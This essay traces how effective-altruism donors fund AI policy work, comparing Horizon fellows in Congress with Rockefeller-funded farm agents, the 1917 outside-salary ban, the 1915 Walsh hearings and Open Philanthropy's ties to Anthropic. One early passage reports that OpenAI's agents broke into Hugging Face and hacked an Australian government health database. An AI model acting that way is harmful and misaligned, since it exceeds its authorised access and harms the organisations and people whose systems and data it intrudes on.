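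More importantly, both networks depend on people who build AI or invest in it. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks this spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". A contest between two AI companies' allies does little for Raji and the civil rights groups.

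### Who paid for a claim and whether it is true

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If a donor who fears AI pays a researcher to study whether an AI system can deceive its users, the answer depends on what the system does in the tests. A critic who thinks the researcher is wrong has to find a mistake in the research, not just point to who funded it.

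Singer relies on this kind of argument when he says that effective altruists have been "right for some time about AI". His evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in and a hack of an Australian government health database, both by OpenAI's agents. Companies and governments had to deal with those intrusions regardless of who had paid people to predict them.

The same reasoning applies to the critics' money. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that had attacked AI safety advocates. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI that drew 173 million views. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties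 to the White House, Leading the Future and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and concluded that the accusation of running a paid campaign applies to the critics as well as their targets.

Johnston's timing evidence is weak, since a post with 173 million views would provoke a burst of hostile replies whether or not anyone planned them. Johnston also found plenty of critics with no known link to industry. Writers on the left such as Gyauch-Lewis do not work for Andreessen Horowitz, and neither does Futrelle (2026), whose *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* argues that the movement's excesses are far worse than the "doomerism" Trump complains of. If pointing to the source of a claim does not refute it, Johnston's map does not refute the critics either. Johnston does not deny that safety groups are well funded, and accepts that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

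The defence is logically correct, but most people who ask about funding are not trying to disprove anything. A senator cannot check a technical paper and has to rely on experts. The senator learns less from the agreement of ten experts if one donor chose and paid them all than if they reached their views separately, even if each of them is honest and right. The senator can therefore reasonably ask who paid before deciding how much more checking to do.

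Money also affects which true claims people hear. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, accepts that Coxon's fear was heartfelt. But in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) objects that Coxon belonged to an organised movement before he joined the AI companies, and that this movement helped turn his resignation into a worldwide story. This objection would apply even if everything Coxon wrote were true. Still, every campaign tries to publicise its best stories, and the usual remedy is for the other side to publicise its own.

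### Investigations as attacks on ideas

Defenders of foundations often say that politicians investigate them to damage the causes that foundations fund. *Inside Job* (Mintz, 2026), a paper on the MacArthur Foundation's website, describes the Trump administration's actions in 2025 as an effort to undermine philanthropic work on racial justice, climate change, voting rights and other causes. Deepak Bhargava, who leads the Freedom Together Foundation, called the administration's investigation of George Soros's Open Society Foundations one of several "blatant efforts to weaken civil society's ability to hold the government accountable" (The Nation, 2025). More than 100 foundations signed a joint letter in September 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk led to questions about their grants. One critic told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundations were too defensive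 and might try some introspection (*100 Plus Foundations Stand United as White House Goes on the Attack*).

Forlini and Johnston similarly say that opponents of effective altruism attack it in order to stop AI regulation. But they write about the events of 2026, which hardly anyone seems to have connected with the investigations of the last century.

The argument fits some of these historical cases much better than others. It clearly fits the Reece Committee's search for subversion. It is harder to apply to Walsh and Patman, since neither needed to dislike a foundation's ideas to ask about a coal strike or a tax shelter.

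This argument is also hard to combine with the previous one. If a donor's motive cannot make a researcher's finding false, an investigator's motive cannot make an accusation false. A hostile committee may still discover that a foundation concealed a payment. The committee's hostility is a reason to check its evidence carefully, as funding from a single donor is a reason to check a researcher's evidence.

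### How the movement answered in autumn 2026

The attacks of September 2026 reached people who had never heard of effective altruism. The *New York Post* called it a "wacky cult", and a White House memo accused it of putting "shrimp over families", mocking its concern for animals. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort to make Dario Amodei the public face of AI "doomerism", though he now distances himself from effective altruism.

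Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, treated the attention as an opportunity. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he admitted that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" to be misread and that it should explain them better. He also thought it "would be false to say EA is AI safety", since global health had received much more money than AI for many years. Global health's lead is less clear now at Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder. In July it raised its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, which the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* discusses, but it expects to commit at least as much to AI safety this year.

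Singer replied more combatively on 20 October. He contrasted the administration's cuts to foreign aid with the more than 340,000 lives he expects donations through GiveWell to save. This is a strong answer to people who call the movement heartless, but it doesn't address Stretton's objection to the fellowships.

Effective altruists disagreed about whether to reply to the attacks. In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a discussion on the movement's online forum, a conservative who belongs to Humans First complained that the movement's leaders were silent while millions of Americans formed a bad opinion of it. Some answered that replies would only prolong the story, or that members should just keep doing good. Others pointed to Wikipedia page views as a sign that the collapse of FTX had drawn far more attention. A media manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote that the staff were taking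 the attacks seriously. One group invited people to sign a "Declaration of Effective Americanism".

A participant in the same discussion estimated that the Centre had spent $800,000 to $900,000 on marketing and communications in 2025, about 4% of its budget. That fits poorly with Goertzel's description of a movement with a polished media strategy. But other groups spend more. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has spent $2 million to $3 million a year on marketing since 2022, and a campaign over AI would not have to go through the Centre.

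## Does paying people inside government buy influence? The Rockefeller agents and the AI fellows

Tim Stretton objects to the AI fellowships because he thinks a funder with policy goals should not pay people to work on the same issue in Congress. Senators raised a similar objection more than a century ago, when they asked why people with federal appointments were drawing their real pay from Rockefeller charities. Congress banned such payments in 1917. The ban is still a criminal law, but it now covers only the executive branch, so it does not apply to the Senate and House offices where some of the AI fellows work.

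### How a charity came to pay federal farm agents

The General Education Board (1915) described the arrangement in an account of its first twelve years. John D. Rockefeller founded the board in 1902 to promote education, and Congress chartered it the following January. Its officers surveyed the South and found it too poor to pay for schools. White teachers in Alabama earned an average of $151.84 a year and Black teachers $95.53, while the national average was $516. Average farm earnings were as low as $150 a year in some Southern states, but more than $1,000 in Iowa. The board decided that no charity could give the South a school system, and that farmers would pay for one themselves once they had more money, so it looked for a way to teach adult farmers to grow more.

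The board found one in the work of Seaman Knapp, an agent of the US Department of Agriculture. In 1903 the boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton, was driving Texas farmers off their land. Knapp set up a farm at Terrell, Texas, to show that careful growers could still raise a crop. In each district he persuaded a fairly capable farmer to plant good seed in a particular way, then relied on the neighbours to copy whatever worked. The board wanted Knapp to teach the same methods in states that the weevil had not reached.

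Officials held at the time that federal money could go only to interstate purposes. Congress could pay to fight the weevil, which crossed state lines, but not for ordinary lessons in farming, which were a matter for the states. On 20 April 1906 the Secretary of Agriculture and the board's secretary signed an agreement that avoided this limit by using private money. The department would run demonstrations with public money in the infested states and with the board's money in other states. It would appoint and supervise the agents in both, and would control those in the board-funded states "in every respect as fully as any of the agents of the department".

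In 1906 the programme had 24 agents, and the board paid for four. Two years later it had 156, and the board paid for 85. By 1912 there were 639, plus another 155 who worked with clubs for farm children. The board's spending rose almost every year, but its share of the cost peaked early because federal and local spending soon grew faster.

| Year | Federal government | General Education Board | State, county and other local sources | Board's share |
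|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | $40,000 | $7,000 | none | 15% |
| 1907–08 | $85,902 | $69,300 | $4,200 | 43% |
| 1909–10 | $229,449 | $102,000 | $33,714 | 28% |
| 1911–12 | $363,792 | $130,000 | $175,054 | 19% |
| 1913–14 | $375,000 | $252,000 | $490,149 | 23% |
| All years from 1903–04 | $1,922,301 | $925,750 | $1,069,405 | 24% |

These figures cover the South. The board spent another $50,876 in Maine and New Hampshire, where state agricultural colleges ran the work instead of the department.

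### What the board's money bought

Formally, the board's funding gave it no authority. The department made every appointment, paid every bill and received every report. The board got copies of some reports, and its secretary occasionally met officials to discuss new states and activities.

Those discussions gave the board some influence over what the department did next, as the history of the girls' canning clubs shows. In 1910 Knapp began to organise clubs in which each girl grew a tenth of an acre of tomatoes, then canned and sold them. The board gave $5,000 in 1911, $25,000 the next year and $75,000 in May 1913, and local contributions covered the rest. By the end of 1912 the clubs had 134 agents. The department supervised them all but paid none of the cost. Knapp used his last visit to the board's New York offices to arrange the clubs' expansion, so the head of a federal programme was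 asking a private charity, rather than Congress, how far his programme could grow.

The board could not tell an agent what to teach, but it could decide which new activities to pay for. Its money also let the department do work that Congress had not funded and that officials believed Congress had no power to fund. This is probably the most serious objection for a legislature, because Congress controls departments largely by deciding what they may spend. The board's money weakened that control even if all the agents were honest and taught sound lessons.

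The public could not easily see who was paying. The General Education Board acknowledged that the states had no way of knowing whether its money or the government's supported the work within their borders. Farmers called Knapp's technique the "government method", and Knapp described their pride at receiving instructions from Washington. The board did send annual reports to the Interior Department, which printed them, so the funding could be found, but farmers had little reason to look for it.

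Some of the programme's helpers held federal posts in name only. The county school superintendents who usually ran the boys' corn clubs became special agents of the department for one dollar a year. The title gave them free government postage, which they used to send instructions and collect the boys' reports.

The board estimated that Knapp's methods roughly doubled a crop. In 1912 demonstration farms produced 1,054.8 pounds of seed cotton an acre, against a general average of 579.6. This comparison overstates the effect, because Knapp looked for capable farmers, who would probably have beaten the average anyway. The growth of local funding is better evidence, since states and counties are unlikely to have spent so much on lessons that farmers found useless. In 1909 Virginia's legislature set up an agricultural board and gave it $15,000, which supported the demonstrations. Alabama's legislature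 gave $25,000 the next year. By 1913–14 local sources were paying more than either the Rockefeller board or the federal government.

The board had wanted this to happen from the start. It believed a foundation could try things that governments found hard to begin, then hand over the successful ones and spend its money elsewhere. Rob Reich recommends much the same approach to donors today.

### The Senate's questions

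On 1 April 1914 the Senate asked the Secretary of Agriculture to explain the board's relation to his department's work. The government printed his reply as the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Rockefeller foundation* (1914). The title is misleading because the board was older than the Rockefeller Foundation and legally separate from it, but senators tended to treat the two as one.

The Smith-Lever Act became law on 8 May, five weeks after the Senate's request. The act established the Cooperative Extension System, in which public agricultural colleges teach farmers in partnership with federal, state and local governments, according to The Hagstrom Report's *Ag committees honor centennial of Cooperative Extension Service* (2014). Every state accepted the act's terms, according to *A History of Ag Ext Work in US 1785 1923*, an Agriculture Department history. The board's part in the federal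 programme ended the same year. The board described this as a success, saying its demonstrations had worked so well that the constitutional doubts had disappeared and the government would now take over and extend the teaching.

Congress therefore continued the work but changed who paid for it. This suggests that it objected to Rockefeller money on the federal payroll rather than to farming practices such as deep ploughing.

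The ending also supports the less comfortable conclusion that a private board bought a great deal of influence for little money, if influence means getting the government to adopt your idea. For less than $1 million, the board had helped to create a permanent federal programme.

But others had the same idea as the board. The Agriculture Department's history shows that New York's legislature gave Cornell's experiment station $8,000 in 1894 for work with fruit growers and had raised the sum to $25,000 by 1897. Ohio's state university hired a superintendent of extension work in 1905, and Iowa put $15,000 into extension and experiments in 1906. Congress might well have created a national system without Rockefeller, though perhaps later and with less influence from Knapp. Anyone who credits Open Philanthropy with a law on AI safety will face the same problem, because other people were asking for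 such laws too.

Besides their questions about agriculture, senators asked in August 1914 about the army's dealings with the same charities, which led to the U.S. War Department's *Rockefeller and Carnegie Foundations* (1914). On 4 January 1917, two months before the ban, they turned to the Bureau of Education, then part of the Interior Department. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *General Education Board of the Rockefeller Foundation and Carnegie Foundation* (1917) contains the Commissioner of Education's statement on the bureau's relations with foundations and other private organisations.

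### The ban of 1917

Foundation-paid staff at the Bureau of Education prompted the ban on outside salaries for government employees. The Supreme Court traced the ban's origin in *Crandon v. United States* (1990), which FindLaw reproduces. The bureau had been paying some employees a nominal dollar a year while private organisations, such as the Rockefeller Foundation and universities, paid their real salaries. Senator Chamberlain of Oregon complained that "agencies which seem to me to be inimical to the education of the youth" were working through the bureau, and he proposed an amendment to its appropriation. The amendment became law on 3 March 1917 and barred government officials and employees from receiving a salary in connection with their services from a source outside government.

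In a separate opinion in *Crandon*, Justice Antonin Scalia added that more than one agency had apparently hired people this way. He also cited a 1959 Justice Department memorandum, which recorded that the ban's sponsor had objected particularly to staff paid by the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations.

Chamberlain plainly disliked what he thought these bodies were doing to education, but his dislike led to a neutral rule that applied to a friendly university as much as to Rockefeller. The practice he had found was real, and the rule has lasted longer than his complaint about the funders.

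The ban dates from 1917 and was replaced by a later version before the present one, section 209, was enacted in 1962, according to notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile, a website on customs law. In the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, section 209 makes it a crime for employees of the executive branch, independent agencies or the District of Columbia to take a salary, or a supplement to one, from an outsider for their government work, and for the outsider to pay it. Money from a state, county or city treasury is exempt, so a county could still share the cost of a farm agent, but a foundation could not.

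Under section 209, the government does not have to show that the payment changed a decision. The Court described the section as a preventive rule, and held that good faith, full disclosure and excellent work are no excuse. On this point the law is closer to Stretton's position than to that of David Skaggs, who asked only for disclosure.

*Crandon* shows how narrow the rule can be. The aircraft maker Boeing paid a total of $485,000 to five executives who were leaving for government jobs, to make up for part of what they would lose. All nine justices agreed that Boeing and the executives had not broken the law. The majority based its decision on the timing of the payments. As the Office of Government Ethics' *Crandon v. U.S., 494 U.S. 152 (1990)* (1990) summarises, section 209 applies only if the recipient is a government employee when the money arrives, so a company may pay an executive a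 large sum even the day before he or she becomes an official.

Scalia reached the same result for a different reason. He read the ban as covering only regular salary, which he thought carried the greatest risk of corruption, and noted that people describe a corrupt official as being "on someone's payroll". On either reading, section 209 forbids a monthly outside salary paid while the recipient works in a federal agency, unless an exception applies.

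### How the exceptions grew

In 1940 Attorney General Robert Jackson advised President Roosevelt that universities could keep paying professors who took leave to advise the government during the wartime emergency. Scalia called those professors "almost the precise equivalent" of the foundation-paid employees of 1917. In 1959 the Justice Department approved cash awards for outstanding officials, funded by John D. Rockefeller III. Three years before, the Comptroller General had advised that an earlier form of the awards, which paid for study and living expenses, would break the law. Scalia saw a "delicious irony" in the fact that a rule against Rockefeller salaries allowed Rockefeller prizes.

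Congress rewrote the conflict-of-interest laws in 1962, partly to make recruitment easier. Attorney General Robert Kennedy said the government needed temporary help from people with special knowledge whose main jobs were elsewhere. Horizon's founder makes much the same argument about AI. The new section 209 exempted "special Government employees", whom the Senate Manual defines as people who do temporary work for at most 130 days a year.

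It also exempted employees whom the government does not pay at all, which is strange given how the ban began. Under section 209, a foundation may not add to the salary of an official who earns a dollar a year, but it may pay the whole salary of one who earns nothing. Other laws limit when agencies can accept unpaid work, so the exemption is narrower than it looks.

Later exceptions were more specific. Since 2002, employees of private companies on certain official exchanges may keep their company pay while working in an agency. Section 209 also exempts moving expenses, but not salaries, for fellowship programmes established by statute or by the president. Congress amended the section again in 2024, according to OpenJurist.

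Congress also considered applying the rule to itself. In 1958 the staff of a House subcommittee found that the old wording did not clearly cover members of Congress or judges, and recommended a version that named all three branches of government. The proposal failed, and when Congress rewrote the law in 1962, it named the executive branch but not the legislature or the courts.

### How the AI fellowships are lawful

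A Horizon fellow's legal position depends on the host organization. A fellow at a think tank has no government job, so section 209 does not apply. A fellow at the State Department does government work for an outside salary, so they need a legal exception.

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* identifies the exception as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The law allows temporary staff exchanges between federal agencies and other employers, such as state governments, universities and some nonprofits. The outside employer can keep paying the staff it sends to an agency.

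Politico's article also cites the act as the reason that nonprofits can pay fellows on Capitol Hill. This is doubtful, because the act concerns exchanges with agencies, and fellows who work for senators and representatives do not need an exception to Section 209, which does not cover those members' staff. Congressional fellows come under the ethics rules that the House and the Senate each set for themselves. The difference matters because a nonprofit that pays a Commerce Department official without a valid exception risks prosecution, but it can pay an aide to a senator who oversees that department if the Senate's rules allow it.

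There is an argument for treating Senate offices and agencies differently. Voters can remove a senator, who has to defend every bill in public, while an agency official may make decisions that nobody outside the agency notices. A senator can also ignore a fellow's advice. But a senator's office benefits from free staff, so it is a poor judge of whether they are a good idea. An agency that wants free help has to comply with section 209, a law it did not write.

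### What Horizon's fellows do

Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, and later set up a separate organisation that could pay the fellows itself. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Bordelon that it took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even at the beginning. Open Philanthropy's first grant was worth about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows in the first group. At the usual 2023 salary of $105,000, that would have covered their pay for well over a year, with the rest available for training and other costs. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

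In October 2023 the fellows were close to the people writing AI law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Other current and former fellows were at the House Science Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Horizon has since grown. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports more than 50 placements, at hosts including the Commerce Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Brookings Institution, a think tank. It also reports that Horizon had found a post for every fellow, and that everyone who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge wrote it to encourage donations to Horizon, so its praise needs some discounting. If the retention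 figure is right, though, a funder that pays for a year or two of someone's work may help start a career that lasts decades.

In its August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but added that applicants did not have to "share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023 that invitation no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship. Even if neither organisation screened applicants for their beliefs, the wording of an advertisement can affect who applies. People who worry about engineered pandemics are more likely to answer one that mentions catastrophic risks than people who think the subject is a distraction.

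Open Philanthropy's description of the job included "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 show at least two fellows in the room with senators and the heads of technology companies.

Some offices described the fellows' roles to Bordelon in more modest terms. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator made the decisions and that senior aides always supervised the fellow. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked under its policy staff to advance the committee's own priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness. Young's fellow had little to do with AI and spent more time on a biotechnology commission. Richard Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with his licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply.

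Nobody in these accounts points to a clause that a fellow wrote or removed. Such evidence would be hard to find even if fellows were very influential, because bills carry the names of members, not their aides. One could compare the bills an office sponsored before and after its fellow arrived, or compare offices that hosted fellows with similar offices that didn't. But a senator who already cares about AI is more likely to ask for an AI fellow, so even a clear difference might reflect the senator's interests more than the fellow's.

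The farm programme had an easier test. Anyone could weigh the cotton.

### An agent in 1912 and a fellow in 2023

A farm agent in North Carolina in 1912 can be compared with the AI fellow in Heinrich's office in 2023. The board spent $25,000 in the state in 1911–12, and by 1912 agents worked in 56 of its counties.

| | Farm agent, 1912 | Senate fellow, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected them? | The Department of Agriculture | Horizon chose the fellow, and the senator's office agreed to take them |
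| Who paid them? | The board, through the department | Horizon, which began with Open Philanthropy's money |
| Who supervised them? | The department's district and state agents | The senator's senior aides |
| Who could dismiss them? | The department | The office could end the placement, and Horizon controlled the salary |
| What could the public learn? | The board published yearly reports, but states could not tell who paid for their agents | Horizon named its fellows and their offices, but not how much of its money came from each funder |

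The entry on dismissal is partly an inference. The 1906 agreement gave the department complete control of the agents, which must have included the power to dismiss them. Levine said the cost of the fellows' programme would depend on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend for another year, so the host has a say in whether a fellow stays. An office can presumably also send a fellow away early, and an organisation that pays a salary can usually stop paying it.

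Supervision is much the same in both cases, and the largest difference is in selection. The department picked its own agents and the board paid for them, whereas Heinrich's office could take a Horizon fellow only from the people Horizon had accepted. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices, so an office is free to refuse. But to get a free expert, it has to take someone an outside organisation has chosen and trained. Horizon therefore has a power over personnel that the board said it never had.

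The board's money went through the department, so each agent dealt with one employer, whereas Horizon pays its fellows directly. In this respect the fellows are closer to the staff of the Bureau of Education in 1917, whose real salaries came directly from outside organisations.

The AI fellowships are more transparent than the Rockefeller arrangement was. Anyone could look up who employed Heinrich's fellow on Horizon's website, but a North Carolina farmer could not have learned who was paying for the agent who told him to plough in the autumn. Horizon's sources of money, however, are harder to trace than its fellows.

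Farm agents taught people to select seed and space their rows, and farmers could see for themselves whether the advice worked. But a Senate fellow may help write rules that bind everyone, and the effects of those rules may not be clear for years. If a funder's views skew the fellow's advice, the error does more harm and is much harder to notice.

The "general agents" of the Peabody Education Fund, an older charity for Southern schools, are a better match for that part of the fellow's job. According to the board's book, they helped state officials to obtain laws in favour of public education, and legislatures often invited them to address joint sessions. Alabama wrote the fund into a statute that let the state spend up to $500 a district on summer training for teachers, but never more than the fund had paid. The Peabody agents influenced laws, but as known representatives of a private fund.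 Rockefeller's farm agents held government appointments, but they taught farmers and did not advise legislators. A congressional fellow on an outside salary both works inside the government and advises lawmakers.

The two funders had fairly similar motives, in that both expected the public to benefit. The board wanted Southerners to become rich enough to pay for schools, and Open Philanthropy wanted the government to take catastrophic risks seriously. The board hoped that governments would eventually take over the cost, and Zwetsloot now hopes the same.

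The checks on both arrangements are weak because the office that expects to benefit also gives the approval. In 1906 the department that wanted the money approved the agreement, and the Senate did not demand an explanation until eight years later. Federal agencies now have to satisfy section 209, but a Senate office does not, and it decides for itself whether to accept a fellow it expects to benefit from.

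With both the farm agents and the AI fellows, an outside organisation used its money to decide which parts of the government would get more staff, and for what kind of work. The fellowships give outsiders more scope for influence than Rockefeller's board had, because Horizon chooses the fellows and some of them work on legislation. A senator who thought the farm agents improper in 1914 would therefore have had stronger grounds for objecting to a Senate fellow in 2023.

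The same history is a reason not to simply ban the fellowships. Farmers needed the agents, and Congress had already passed a law to pay for their work when the Rockefeller money stopped. If outside salaries were banned in congressional offices, Congress would similarly need to replace the funding.

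## Does it matter that the donor has money in the industry? The 1915 Rockefeller hearings and Anthropic shares

In October 1914 the Rockefeller Foundation announced a study of how employers and workers could avoid conflict. Its president, John D. Rockefeller Jr., was also a director of a Colorado coal company whose miners had been on strike for a year, and his family was the company's largest shareholder. The US Commission on Industrial Relations, under Frank Walsh, asked whether a charity could fairly study a subject in which its founders had such a large financial interest. Critics now ask a similar question about Dustin Moskovitz, who funds research on the dangers of AI and was an early investor in Anthropic.

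### The charter that Congress refused

The General Education Board got its federal charter in 1903 with little trouble. The elder Rockefeller then wanted a federal charter for a much larger charity, and Senator Jacob Gallinger of New Hampshire introduced the bill in March 1910. Rockefeller had already set aside about $50 million in Standard Oil shares. The board's charter confined it to education in the United States, but the new foundation could do almost anything that promised to advance human welfare, at home or abroad.

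The federal government was then suing to break up Standard Oil, and it won in the Supreme Court in May 1911. Attorney General George Wickersham advised President Taft to oppose the bill. He thought it strange for Congress to perpetuate a fortune in Rockefeller's name while the government's lawyers were attacking it. He also warned that a few men with so much money and such vague purposes could become a corrupting influence. Taft agreed.

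Rockefeller's advisers offered large concessions. They would cap the endowment at $100 million and spend the income rather than accumulate it. A group that included the president of the United States, the chief justice and the heads of several universities would be able to veto new trustees. The House passed the amended bill in January 1913, but the Senate never voted on it. Rockefeller then turned to New York State, which granted a charter that May without any of these limits.

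Congress thus lost the chance to have a public veto over trustees. The opponents mainly objected to how Rockefeller had made his money and how much power it would give a few trustees. Until the strike in Colorado soon afterward, nobody could point to any of the foundation's work that might benefit the family's businesses.

### Ludlow and the hiring of Mackenzie King

The Rockefellers owned about 40% of the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company. In September 1913 its miners, and those of neighbouring companies, went on strike for union recognition, an eight-hour day and enforcement of the state's mining laws. The companies evicted the strikers from company houses, and the union housed them in tents. On 20 April 1914 the Colorado National Guard, which had recruited many company guards, attacked the largest camp, at Ludlow. About 20 people died, including two women and 11 children who suffocated in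 a pit under a burning tent.

Two weeks before Ludlow, Rockefeller Jr. told a House subcommittee that he would not make the company recognise the union. The chairman asked whether he would hold to that if it cost all his property and killed all his employees. Rockefeller replied, "It is a great principle." After Ludlow, newspapers and protesters blamed him personally.

In June he met William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian minister of labour who had settled many strikes. The foundation hired King that autumn, at $12,000 a year, to direct its study of industrial relations. The study was officially about labour disputes in general, but King was soon also advising Rockefeller on how to end the trouble in Colorado.

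The appointment alarmed Walsh, a Kansas City lawyer. Congress had created his commission in 1912 to find the causes of industrial unrest, and now a private body was going to study much the same subject under a charity president whose family owned a mine where workers were on strike. Before the end of 1914, the commission decided to investigate the foundations themselves.

### What Walsh asked and what the letters showed

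At hearings in New York in January and February 1915, the commission asked about foundations in general as well as about Colorado. It asked who controlled them, whether their size was dangerous, and whether a gift could make a college or church reluctant to criticise the giver. John Haynes Holmes, a Unitarian minister, called such foundations "repugnant to the whole idea of a democratic society". The lawyer Louis Brandeis thought well of the men then in charge but worried about their successors.

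Rockefeller Jr. answered that New York could amend or repeal the foundation's charter if the foundation abused its powers. On the strike, he presented himself as a director who left labour questions to the managers in Colorado. His courtesy and apparent openness impressed many who heard him.

The commission then subpoenaed his correspondence and questioned him again in May. The letters showed that he had followed the strike closely and had encouraged the managers' refusal to deal with the union. They also showed that in August 1914, before the foundation announced its study, King had sent Rockefeller a plan for joint boards of workers and managers, and that Rockefeller had passed it on to the company. The plan would let miners raise complaints without the union.

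Walsh asked whether King would investigate Colorado and publish what he found. King argued that advising Rockefeller privately was a better way to achieve reform than public exposure. He may have been right about what would persuade Rockefeller, but the miners had no access to this advice, so they could not judge whether it was fair to them.

The letters show that King was both the foundation's researcher and the family's adviser in a dispute that he was supposed to understand impartially. That was a conflict of interest, whatever he or Rockefeller intended. The letters do not prove that the foundation's trustees hired King to help the coal company. Rockefeller seems to have believed that a solution in Colorado would be useful to industry everywhere, and a scholar of labour disputes could hardly ignore the most notorious one in the country.

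### Two reports and no law

The commission had nine members, three each for employers, unions and the public, and they could not agree on a report. Basil Manly, the director of research, wrote one that Walsh and the three union members signed. In it, Manly argued that the men who controlled much of American industry were extending their control to education and social service through foundations.

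Manly's report recommended requiring a federal charter for any nonprofit corporation with more than $1 million and more than one specific function. The charter would limit the corporation's funds, define its powers exactly, stop it from accumulating unspent income and open its investments and spending to inspection. To enter a new field, its trustees would have to agree unanimously, notify Congress and wait six months. If this rule had applied in 1914, the foundation could not have started King's study so quickly or quietly.

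The report also recommended that Congress investigate all large endowed institutions, including religious ones, and spend more on education and social service. It argued that the government could best counter the influence of foundations by doing similar work itself. Congress had just done this with farm demonstrations under the Smith-Lever Act.

The other five members supported a report by the economist John Commons and Florence Harriman, two of the three public members. They mainly proposed a permanent industrial commission to handle labour disputes, and did not adopt Manly's charter scheme. Only four of the nine members therefore supported the strongest proposals against foundations.

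Congress published the reports and many volumes of testimony but passed no law to regulate foundations. Instead, in October 1917, it introduced an income tax deduction for charitable gifts, which made it cheaper for the rich to endow foundations. The hearings had embarrassed Rockefeller, but foundations were left to make any changes in how they handled conflicts of interest themselves.

### How the foundation changed its practice

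Rockefeller visited Colorado in September 1915, and the miners voted to accept a version of King's plan the next month. They could elect representatives to committees on safety, housing and grievances, but the company still refused to recognise the union. Many employers copied the plan, and union leaders attacked it as a way to keep real unions out. King published his general conclusions in 1918 as *Industry and Humanity* and became prime minister of Canada in 1921.

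The foundation's officers had been considering an institute for economic research, but they dropped the idea and concentrated on medicine and public health, where few people suspected the Rockefellers of protecting a business. For years the foundation avoided running studies of contested economic questions under its own name.

Rockefeller money funded social research again in the 1920s, but less directly. Another family charity, the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, paid universities and independent bodies such as the Social Science Research Council and the National Bureau of Economic Research, and left the research to them. The bureau's directors came from universities, business and labour, and a director who disagreed with a study could publish a dissent with it. The Rockefeller Foundation absorbed the memorial's social science work in 1929.

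This was a real improvement on hiring King, because a professor on a university salary did not report to Rockefeller, and a union representative on a board could object to a finding before it was published. But an intermediary that needs next year's grant still has a reason to please the donor. The new practice also made it harder for the public to see who had funded a study, unless the intermediary named its funders.

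### The ties between Open Philanthropy and the AI companies

Open Philanthropy's connections with AI companies began with OpenAI. In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant for safety work. Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, later sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. According to the article that Jacobine reproduces, Moskovitz, Tuna and their foundation own no shares in OpenAI, and Moskovitz eventually fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business.

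Several of the ties involve Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and its former chief executive. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017, the year of the grant, to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic had hired him to work on AI safety.

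Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. He was also a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote. In October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI governance grants, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Open Philanthropy told Politico that he had no financial interest in the company. But as a director he had a duty to Anthropic, while he was also helping to decide which groups should get money to propose rules for it.

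The tie through RAND was less direct. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. That September he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. He also recommended to Congress that it license advanced AI. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts, that he was a "financially disinterested trustee", and that its rules kept funders from influencing its analysis.

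These people probably knew one another because they had been worrying about the same danger since the field was tiny, but their ties still create a conflict of interest. A grantmaker whose spouse runs an AI company may find it hard to fund that company's harshest critics, even if the grantmaker owns no shares in it.

In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares, then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling them. By the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the shares were worth "billions", according to the New York Times article in Jacobine. The couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

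### What a change in the share price is worth

Outsiders don't know the nonprofit's name, so they cannot work out what share of its assets is in Anthropic. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of tax filings, puts the foundation's total assets at $7.94 billion, but its latest figures are for the year to June 2024, before the transfer. A later return should list the shares if Good Ventures received them, but if a separate charity did, they may not be among Good Ventures' assets.

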